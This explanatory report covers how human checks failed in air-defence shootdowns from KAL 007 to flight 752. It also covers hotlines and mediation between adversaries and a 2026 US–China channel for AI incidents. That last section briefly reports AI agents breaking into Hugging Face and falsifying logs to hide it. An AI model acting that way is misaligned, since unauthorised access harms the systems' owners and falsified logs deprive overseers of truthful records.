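Slemon, Petrov and Perroots each doubted signs of a threat, but air-defence crews in similar positions have believed such signs and fired. People approved or took the shot in a series of shootdowns between 1983 and 2020, and a Hawaii state employee sent the public a false missile warning in 2018. Investigators later had tapes, computer records or logs for much of what happened, and these are more reliable than memoirs as evidence of what information each layer had.

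### Korean Air Lines 007, 1983

On 31 August 1983, a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 left Anchorage for Seoul with 269 people aboard. Its autopilot held a constant magnetic heading instead of following the navigation system, and over the next five hours the airliner drifted north of its route and crossed the Kamchatka Peninsula and Sakhalin Island, both Soviet territory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, had the flight recorders and the tapes of the Soviet command centres for its second investigation, in 1993. ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* reports no sign that the crew ever noticed the drift.

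The error began with the airliner's identification. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been circling near Kamchatka, and the airliner passed south of it at about 16:00 UTC. According to ICAO, the Soviet air defence command assumed that the intruder was an RC-135 because its track and the RC-135's radio traffic resembled earlier intrusions. Plotters on Kamchatka marked it as one unidentified aircraft, and fighters took off but failed to find it. At 17:27 the general commanding in the Sakhalin area heard that an RC-135 was coming, although the identification was still provisional. Plotters on Sakhalin picked up the track at 17:45 and marked it as one military aircraft, although nobody had seen it in the meantime.

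Several people had doubts about what the intruder was. The Aviationist's *Airspace violations* (2011) reports that General Valeri Kamensky, who commanded air defence in the Soviet Far East, wanted it destroyed only if someone could establish that it was not a passenger plane. His subordinate, General Anatoly Kornukov, thought this check was unnecessary because the plane had already flown over Kamchatka. In a recording quoted in The Moscow Times' *Cannonballs and Missile Tests* (2011), one commander says, "Maybe it's a civilian craft, or God knows what," and the other answers, "What civilian?" According to The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007*, one officer kept urging caution because the intruder had flown so straight for so long.

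Most of the checks the Soviet forces tried could not show whether the target was an RC-135 or an airliner. At 18:08 a fighter pilot saw the target but could not make out its type in the dark. Someone suggested that four contrails would mean an RC-135, but a 747 also has four engines. ICAO records that the pilot then interrogated the target with the Soviet electronic identification system and got no reply, but a foreign airliner could not have replied to that system.

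At 18:17 an officer said again that the target might be a passenger aircraft. The command centre reasoned that it could not be one if it showed no lights, and confirmed the task to destroy it. A minute later the fighter pilot reported that the aircraft's navigation lights and flashing beacon were on. His controllers told him to flash his own lights and fire a warning burst, but ICAO notes that his cannon had no tracer rounds, and the airliner's crew showed no sign of seeing him. Nobody called the airliner by radio. ICAO found that when it climbed to a new cruising altitude, the commanders mistook this for evasion. At 18:22 they ordered it destroyed, and at 18:26 a missile hit it, killing everyone aboard.

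ICAO concludes that time had become the most important factor because the target was about to leave Soviet airspace. Unlike staff in a missile warning centre, the commanders did not have to decide before a warhead might land. If they had waited, they would have lost a chance to punish an intruder.

The pilot, the controllers and at least two generals could each have stopped or delayed the shot. But each level had inherited the same label from the one before, so the series of approvals gave less protection against a mistake than it should have. This was a common-cause failure like the one at NORAD, except that the shared cause was an assumption rather than a faulty chip.

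The Soviet government claimed to have proof that the airliner was on an American spy mission. Transcripts that Russia released years later showed this was false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release*. The United States restricted Soviet civil aviation but continued arms talks, and no armed clash followed. In 1984 ICAO's member states agreed on a treaty amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. ICAO also published a manual on interception that year and tightened its rules from 1986. These changes address how a fighter should make contact with an airliner, but they don't stop a command centre from treating a provisional identification as settled.

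### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. This counts as a missed attack because the ship never fired back. US commanders then received revised rules of engagement emphasising that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

Fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. The Airbus was on a routine flight to Dubai with about 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combined system for radar tracking, displays and missile control.

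| Time (UTC) | Recorded by the ship's system | Done or reported by people |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | About 6,000 feet; a transponder code of the type airliners use | An operator reports a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet and climbing | The captain tells his flagship that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
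| 06:52 | 8,400 to 10,000 feet and climbing | The aircraft reaches 20 miles and the captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet and climbing | The captain hears that it is descending and speeding up, and decides to fire |
| 06:54 | Nearly 13,000 feet at launch | Two missiles hit the aircraft |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the device that queried transponders kept pointing at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds because he had to move it by hand. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a reply to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground there. After the ship received the code, key members of the air-defence team believed they were tracking an F-14.

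The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the airliner never descended before the missiles hit. The petty officer who made most of them had the correct altitude on his own console. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what he already expects. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, also thought the petty officer might have confused range with altitude, since the range was falling. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him, and testified that he trusted the people making them. The ship's large screens, where the captain was following the gunboats, could not show altitude in real time.

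Senior officers disagreed about how much the last report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had come from an airfield used by fighters, was still approaching and was not answering calls. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data.

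*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of algorithm aversion, stating that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the result. The investigation supports a weaker claim, that the crew misread or ignored correct measurements, partly because a piece of equipment was awkward to use. Aegis measured the altitude and recorded the transponder code correctly, but Crowe pointed out that it was never meant to identify types of aircraft.

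The flagship and the frigate USS Sides could also have helped. The flagship's commander agreed to the engagement on condition that the Vincennes first warn the aircraft. But he had no usable live data link, and the airline schedules were in another office, so he was judging a description that already contained the error. On the Sides, two crew members thought the aircraft was an airliner and said they had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention to another one. The investigation's timeline records no message from the Sides to the Vincennes about either view.

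The radio warnings also failed as a check. The Vincennes sent some on a military distress frequency, including one addressed to an "Iranian F-14", and others on the civil distress frequency. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to monitor the civil frequency. The ship also didn't make clear which aircraft it was calling, and the captain took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility.

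Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the transponder query move with the selected aircraft, including an aircraft's transponder code in warnings, and training crews with simulated airliners among hostile targets. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement and no disciplinary action. Crist issued the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for not checking the information he gave the captain, but the defence secretary had the letter withdrawn.

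The first American account was wrong about the airliner's speed, altitude and flight path, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported when the investigation came out. Iran called the shooting reckless and took the United States to the International Court of Justice. President Reagan sent a note of deep regret, according to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault. Iran did not respond with an open military attack, and two weeks after the shooting it accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

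### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system whose computers classify the objects its radar tracks and display them to a crew as icons. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that another Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

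The Tornado was returning from a mission on the night of 22–23 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's transponder should have identified it as friendly but had failed. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) says that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide. They believed they were under attack and fired. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report reported that US Central Command blamed the faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

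Besides the transponder, a British inquiry blamed the computer's overly broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and the crew's lack of communications that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They were the last people who could have stopped the shot, but almost all their information about the target came from the computer they were supposed to check.

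On 2 April another battery mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, despite the procedures in force after the Tornado's loss.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the systems had too much autonomy, that their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, and that the batteries could not combine their own data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board found the problem "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why it had never received a robust fix. Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the losses happened even though human operators were in the loop.

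The board also called the Patriot a "substantial success", because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, so nearly everything that a Patriot radar tracked was friendly. If each sortie passed one battery once, and the computer mistook one in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A missile report could therefore be a poor reason to fire, even if the computer classified almost every aircraft correctly.

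Britain and the United States were allies, so the Tornado's loss led to inquiries but not a diplomatic crisis. The fighter's bombing of the radar is closer to escalation, because a machine's false track led the pilot to attack his own side.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its air defence forces expected an American counterattack, but the government left civilian airspace open. Ukraine International Airlines 752, a Boeing 737 with 176 people aboard, took off from Tehran at 06:12, almost an hour late.

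Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that a mobile air-defence unit of the Revolutionary Guards had changed position during the night without realigning its radar. This left the radar's directions wrong by about 105 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to the operator to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. He tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. His rules did not allow him to fire without the centre's permission. He fired anyway, within about three minutes of the takeoff, and launched a second missile about half a minute later, and everyone aboard the airliner died.

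Following the procedure would therefore have prevented the shot. Controllers had also cleared the flight with the military before it started its engines, so people elsewhere in the air-defence network could have identified it. But the only safeguard against the launch was the operator's willingness to obey the rule, and he apparently thought a cruise missile was seconds away.

This account relies on information from Iran, the state responsible for the shooting. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shooting, but complained that Iran had offered little proof of the misaligned radar or the failed message. The team also blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open and for poor command and control of the air-defence units.

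Iran denied for three days that it had shot the airliner down. When it admitted doing so, Iranians protested. An Iranian court later sentenced ten members of the armed forces, and in 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice. Canada also started an international effort to share warnings about flying near conflicts. Such warnings would help airlines avoid those areas but would not help an air-defence operator recognise an airliner. The confrontation with the United States subsided, and the shootdown did not revive it.

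### The Hawaii missile alert, 2018

The 2018 false alarm in Hawaii involved a public alert rather than a weapon. On the morning of 13 January, a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill during a shift change. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill". One warning officer later said he had believed the threat was real. At 8:07 he selected the live alert and clicked yes on the confirmation prompt, and phones across Hawaii received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. His colleagues knew it was a drill, but he could send the alert without their approval.

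The Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator for emergency alerts, found that Hawaii's emergency management agency confirmed within about three minutes that there was no missile. The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped further transmissions, but it did not notify people who had already received the false alert. It had no correction ready, so staff had to write one and work out which type of alert they could send it under. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert.

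The agency then required two people to send an alert and prepared a correction in advance. The second person, a check in series, would probably have stopped this alert, but would also slightly delay a real warning, in a place where people might have about a quarter of an hour to find shelter. The prepared correction would not delay a warning. In Hawaii, as with the Pacific command aircraft in June 1980, correcting the assessment did not by itself stop the response that the alarm had set off.

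The alert came during a tense period between the United States and North Korea, but there was no known North Korean military response. The state agency could not order any military action, and US Pacific Command knew at once that there was no missile. The dispute that followed stayed within the United States. The agency dismissed the warning officer, and its head resigned.

### Four ways of failing, and their repairs

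In the shootdowns, people with the power to stop a wrong action failed in four ways, and some cases fit more than one. The operator who fired at flight 752 both acted alone and trusted a wrong display, and the officers on the flagship who approved the Vincennes's shot had adopted its crew's assumption about the aircraft. The Hawaii false alert fits none of these types because there was no second check that could have failed.

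| Failure | Clearest case | Repair that fits | What the repair can worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a wrong machine | Patriot | Give the crew independent data and train them to question classifications | Overruling a right machine; missed attacks |
| Overruling a right machine | Vincennes | Show the key measurements to the person deciding, and check spoken reports against them | Trusting a wrong machine |
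| Acting when cut off from command | Flight 752 | A lock that prevents firing without permission, and backup communications | Missed attacks when an enemy jams the link |
| Every layer sharing one assumption | Korean Air Lines 007 | A separate source of identification, and labels that show how certain they are | Delay; dismissing a true warning |

The most troublesome conflict is between the first two repairs. An instruction to go by the display might have saved Iran Air 655, but it would have made firing on flight 752 more likely, because that display was wrong. Training Patriot crews to doubt their computer would help when it misclassifies a Tornado but hurt when the next object really is a missile. General advice to trust the machine more, or less, can therefore only shift errors from one type to the other. Crews need a way to check whether the machine is right, such as a second sensor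 or a test of the radar's alignment. Experiments on automation bias can show how much people rely on machines on average, but not whether a particular radar is misaligned.

The cases of the Stark and the Vincennes suggest that such trade-offs occur in practice. After the Stark failed to recognize an attack in time, the US Navy encouraged its captains to fire sooner, and Fogarty listed the Stark among the considerations behind the Vincennes's decision to shoot at Iran Air 655. The new rules made it easier to act on false information, but they were not the only cause. The Vincennes was already in a gunfight, and its captain had been wrongly told that an F-14 was diving at his ship.

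More supervision also has mixed effects. A senior officer with access to airline schedules and military clearances might have prevented the shot at flight 752. On Sakhalin, though, senior officers passed the wrong identification down to the pilot and later overrode doubts that his report of lights should have strengthened. A link to command protects against a lone operator's mistake only if the commanders have information of their own, and on 3 July 1988 the American flagship had almost none.

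Locks raise the always/never dilemma again. A lock on the battery near Tehran would have saved 176 people, but an enemy who knew about the lock could disable the battery by jamming its radio. Which risk is worse depends on what the battery protects and how often its communications fail. Near an airport that is still open, the lock seems clearly better.

A few repairs avoid these trade-offs. Showing altitude on the Vincennes's large screens would have given the captain better information without making him more or less inclined to fire. An automatic check that a radar has been realigned after a move would have the same advantage. Fogarty also proposed that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, because ships' crews would be unlikely to mistake an aircraft that high for an attacker. This removes part of the hazard, as Dulac and colleagues advise. Closing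 the airspace over Tehran would have removed the hazard there more completely.

### What accident reports leave out

According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area in 1988. Only some passed near a US warship, but crews must have correctly identified a great many of those, and no board of inquiry counted them. The accidents therefore show how human review can fail but not how often, and the famous rescues likewise don't show how often it succeeds. The accidents also don't show that removing the people would have helped. If the Vincennes had fired automatically at any approaching aircraft from Bandar Abbas that didn't respond, it would still have shot down the airliner.

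The investigating body is often part of the organisation that made the mistake. The published version of the Vincennes inquiry omits the fact that the ship was in Iranian waters when it fired, which Crowe acknowledged on television in 1992. The ship's crew had claimed in radio warnings to be in international waters. ICAO, an international body, produced a report on Korean Air Lines 007, but its Council released the report without endorsing it, according to a British telegram, UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993).

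Tapes correct some of these weaknesses, and they also show that sincere memories can be wrong, which matters for cases without tapes. Several of the Vincennes's crew remembered a descending aircraft. One recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell. No comparable tapes are public for Petrov's alarm or for the conning tower of B-59.

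None of these errors led to a wider war. They were wrong assessments followed by wrong actions, and some were miscalculated escalation. The other side responded mostly with protest, sanctions or litigation. This may have been due more to the victims than to the layers, since the aircraft hit were airliners or belonged to an ally, and the governments involved had reasons to avoid a war. A mistaken strike on a nuclear power's bombers or radars, even one as accidental as India's launch of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in 2022, could provoke a harsher response.

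Governments whose forces fired often made the diplomatic damage worse by denying what had happened or giving a false account. A recent case follows the same pattern. The Insider's *Russian officer's report on December passenger plane strike published by Azerbaijani media* describes a leaked statement in which a Russian soldier says he relayed an order to fire at a target that nobody could see in the fog. The shooting happened during a Ukrainian drone attack on Grozny in December 2024, and the aircraft hit was an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger plane. The statement is unofficial and does not explicitly mention the aircraft. Azerbaijani media published it months after the shooting, while relations with Moscow were deteriorating.

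## Hotlines, notifications and messengers between adversaries

Every layer described so far belongs to one state, and the people in it can only judge the adversary from outside. The adversary often has the information they need, such as whether it has launched a missile, and a channel between the two states can pass that information on. A hotline is a standing link between governments or armed forces. A launch notification is advance notice to other states of a rocket launch. A back channel is a private route around normal diplomacy, and a mediator is a third party that carries messages or proposes terms.

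A message can stop a misreading only if it arrives before the decision, reaches someone involved in that decision, and is believed. Like the checks in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, these conditions must all be met. If each is met 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are met about 73% of the time.

A notification can reach the radar crew before the rocket takes off, but a hotline message usually starts after somebody has noticed a problem, and officials then have to write, approve and translate it. In Blair's reconstruction, the president has about seven minutes to deliberate, which leaves little time for an exchange with Moscow. Hotlines therefore seem better suited to crises that last hours or days.

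### Slow letters in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy announced a naval blockade. He and Khrushchev then negotiated largely through letters that embassy staff had to translate, encode and cable. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a long letter suggesting that he could withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The full text took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington.

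The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Some of Kennedy's advisers wondered whether Khrushchev was still in charge. That same day, while the two leaders were still exchanging letters, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft without Moscow's approval, and another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East.

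That evening Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within months. The president used a back channel because he did not want NATO allies to see him trading away their defences. Dobrynin later recalled that the embassy sent its coded telegrams through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October and had Radio Moscow read out his answer to save time.

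The meeting made the deal easier to accept, but it may not have decided the outcome. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked with Soviet records, found that Khrushchev had already told his colleagues he wanted to retreat before Dobrynin's report reached them. Robert Kennedy's memoir concealed the explicit promise about Turkey, so for years readers could wrongly conclude that firmness alone had worked.

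Other messages were lost or misunderstood. Washington told Moscow which explosive charges its ships would use to signal submarines to surface, but the submarine crews, including B-59's, apparently never received the notice. A KGB officer, Aleksandr Feklisov, discussed a proposal with the American journalist John Scali, and the White House took it as an offer from Khrushchev. Feklisov later said he had no instructions to make an offer, and each man remembered the other proposing the terms.

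The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. It was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Each side wrote in its own language. Written messages gave translators a text to work from and kept leaders from misjudging a tone of voice.

The hotline's first serious test came in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. This is a good example of using a hotline to explain a military movement before it causes alarm. Soviet observers might otherwise have read the flight as American intervention in the war, though nobody can show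 that they would have. Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

A hotline also doesn't help if nobody thinks to use it. Brezhnev's protest about the November 1979 false alarm followed newspaper reports rather than an explanation from Washington.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

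On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northwest coast, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, climbed to about 1,450 kilometres. A Russian early-warning radar in the Murmansk region detected it, and its speed and path looked to the operators like those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile.

Even a single missile could be a threat. Russian planners had considered that an attack might open with one warhead exploding high above the country, which could blind its radars before the main strike. Petrov's reasoning in 1983, that nobody starts a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, was therefore less reassuring in this case.

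Norway had announced the launch in advance to about thirty countries, including Russia. The notice reached the Russian foreign ministry but not the radar crews. One explanation, from an unnamed Russian general, is that officials took the notice's request to warn seafarers literally and told sailors but not the military. According to a Russian newspaper account collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), the notice gave the place but not the time, because the launch depended on the weather. If so, even a crew that had the notice would have needed to match it to what the radar showed.

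Russia Matters sets out conflicting accounts of how far the alarm then rose, from President Boris Yeltsin, the journalist David Hoffman, the former Soviet and Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov, and the nuclear-forces analyst Podvig.

| Account | How far the alarm rose |
|---|---|
| Yeltsin, 1995 | He used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and tracked the rocket with his defence minister and generals |
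| Sokov, 1997 | The system automatically alerted the briefcase, but the alert reportedly did not reach launch teams at missile bases |
| Hoffman, 1998 | All three nuclear briefcases received an alert, and readiness rose throughout the strategic forces |
| Podvig, 2020 | It probably reached the early-warning army's command centre, and very probably did not reach Yeltsin |

The briefcase is a communications terminal that lets the president confer with commanders and authorise nuclear use. A short history by EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, also describes the briefcase reaching Yeltsin and says that Russian nuclear forces went on alert. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. The arms-control advocate Joseph Cirincione wrote that Yeltsin's senior officers had probably told him he must launch.

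Podvig finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Several people had a reason to make the alarm look serious. Russia's war in Chechnya was going badly, and the newspaper Kommersant suggested that week that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. Sources told another paper, Izvestia, that the officers who ran the warning system were resisting a plan to put them under the missile forces, and that the incident let them show Yeltsin how useful they were.

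Podvig also argues that Russia's system was not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile, and that the Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions still applied. He rates the incident's danger at three out of ten. His account is more convincing than Cirincione's because it explains how the system worked and why people might have exaggerated. But it relies on what insiders told him, and Yeltsin's statement contradicts it. Sokov's account falls between the two. He says the alarm reached the top leadership but came nowhere near causing a launch.

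All the accounts agree that the alarm ended when radar showed, within minutes, that the rocket was heading away from Russia, towards Spitsbergen. Nobody in Moscow needed to telephone Oslo. The safeguard between the two states had failed, but Russia caught the mistake with its own safeguards by continuing to track the rocket.

The dispute also affects the 2013 risk model by Barrett and colleagues, which uses this incident as its only case of a leader declining to launch after a top-level false alarm in calm times. If Podvig is right, no leader faced that decision, and by the model's method the average chance that a leader would launch rises from one in three back to one half. The incident would instead be evidence that lower-ranking officers stop such alarms, a safeguard the model estimates from American records.

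Governments made the fairly obvious repair and revised their notification procedures. Going further has been harder. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Officers from both countries would have shared warning data there in real time, so a notice could no longer have got stuck in a ministry.

### The BrahMos launch, 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile during what India called routine maintenance. Pakistan's military said its air force detected it over India at 6:43 p.m., heading towards an Indian test range before it turned towards Pakistan. The missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan at around 40,000 feet and came down near Mian Channu at 6:50 p.m., damaging property but killing nobody.

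The flight took less than seven minutes. In that time, an Indian officer would have had to realise what had happened, get permission to admit it and reach the right person in Pakistan, so there was probably not enough time to call before impact. India could still have called within the hour on the hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations, which their staffs use routinely. It did not use the hotline to explain the launch, and publicly admitted the accident only on 11 March, a day after Pakistan's military had described the missile's path to reporters.

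India may have delayed from embarrassment or because it was still finding out what had happened. Its written agreements with Pakistan also didn't cover the launch. The two countries notify each other before ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile, and a separate agreement on accidents covers only those involving nuclear weapons. Even so, nothing in these agreements prevented an Indian officer from telephoning Pakistan.

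Pakistan had several reasons to hold back. There was only one missile, it had no warhead and hit nothing of military value, and the two countries were not in a crisis. Bloomberg reported that month, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but stopped because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. If this is accurate, Pakistani officers corrected the misreading without help from India. If the same missile had arrived during the fighting of May 2025, it would have been one of many, and Pakistan would have had little reason to suspect an accident.

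India's air force later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Discipline may prevent another accidental launch, but it does not speed up the explanation if one happens. The hotline evidently worked when both sides wanted it to, since the operations directors used it on 10 May 2025 to agree to stop fighting.

### What studies of mediation have measured

Researchers have compared many crises to test whether communication usually helps. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues, 2003) combines data on twentieth-century crises from the International Crisis Behavior project with experiments in which participants negotiated a simulated crisis. In the historical data, mediated crises were more likely to end in compromise and agreement, and tension tended to be lower afterwards. In the experiments, mediators who pressed the parties with incentives did better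 than those who only helped them communicate.

Beardsley and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, separated these styles further. Mediators who used pressure and inducements were the most successful at securing formal agreements and calming the immediate crisis. Simply helping the parties communicate had the strongest association with a lasting reduction in tension. This second finding is the most relevant to hotlines, which carry messages but offer no inducements.

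*Agreement without Peace?* (Beardsley 2008) found that mediation improved the chances of peace in the short run, but that the settlements were more fragile over time, particularly when the mediator had used leverage. Outside pressure can produce an agreement that suits neither side once the pressure ends.

Mediators do not choose crises at random, so these comparisons may overstate the benefit of mediation if mediators avoid hopeless cases, or understate it if they go where the danger is greatest. The studies also measure agreements and later tension, not whether mediators corrected misreadings. A mediator who takes three days to arrange talks could score well in the data but would be too slow to help in an alarm that lasts half an hour.

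Hotlines are harder to study in this way because governments rarely publish logs of their calls. The evidence therefore comes mostly from dramatic cases such as the Liberty. As with the Petrov and Arkhipov cases, researchers cannot calculate a success rate from them.

### Calls that nobody answers, and callers who lie

Sceptics object that channels fail when states need them most, and much of their evidence comes from China. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that American calls on the leaders' hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to restore it, but they used it little. When an American fighter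 shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart.

Besides annoyance, Beijing has a strategic reason for not answering crisis calls. It keeps the risk high on purpose, in the hope that the other side will keep its distance. American officials say their Chinese counterparts compare crisis channels to seat belts for a speeding driver, because a navy that can explain a near-collision may feel free to sail closer. This is Sagan's overcompensation argument applied between states.

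Adversaries can also use these channels to lie. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy met regularly with a Soviet intelligence officer, Georgi Bolshakov, who assured him that Moscow was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. Bolshakov apparently believed this, but his superiors were using him to deceive the Kennedys, who then stopped trusting him. In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, and Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet help. Soviet troops had just overthrown that government, and Carter publicly dismissed the claim as false.

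A message should change a leader's mind less if a liar would often send the same one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that a single incoming missile is a deliberate attack, and the other side then calls it an accident. If attackers would say this half as often as honest governments, the chance falls only to about 5%, but if they would say it one-twentieth as often, it falls to about 0.6%. Details that the receiver can check make lying harder. If India had telephoned at 7 p.m. to say it had fired one unarmed missile, Pakistani officers could have compared that claim with the wreckage and their own radar tracks.

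A false message can also cause escalation. In November 2008, days after gunmen from Pakistan began an attack on Mumbai, Pakistani officials said that a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister had threatened their president with war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. The minister, Pranab Mukherjee, denied making such a threat. When US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice eventually reached him by telephone, he pointed out that he was in his constituency, where he would be unlikely to be if India were about to attack. Whatever the call really was, Pakistan escalated by mistake because of one unverified message, and a mediator whom both sides would talk to helped to correct the error.

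Although these cases count against relying on a channel, they don't give states a reason to go without one. A state that ignores or distrusts a message is usually no worse off than if nobody had sent it. The exceptions are when the message is a convincing lie, or when the channel creates the false confidence that Beijing worries about. Authentication guards against impostors, but it would not have exposed Bolshakov, who really was a Soviet messenger.

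### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The White House announced the agreement five days later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the announcement's wording, which lists a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes the same two arrangements but uses the term AI.

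The danger to prevent here is that an AI system does something its government did not order and the other government mistakes it for an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, investigators there could reasonably have suspected the US government.

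Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would probably trigger a notification. He thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command and control.

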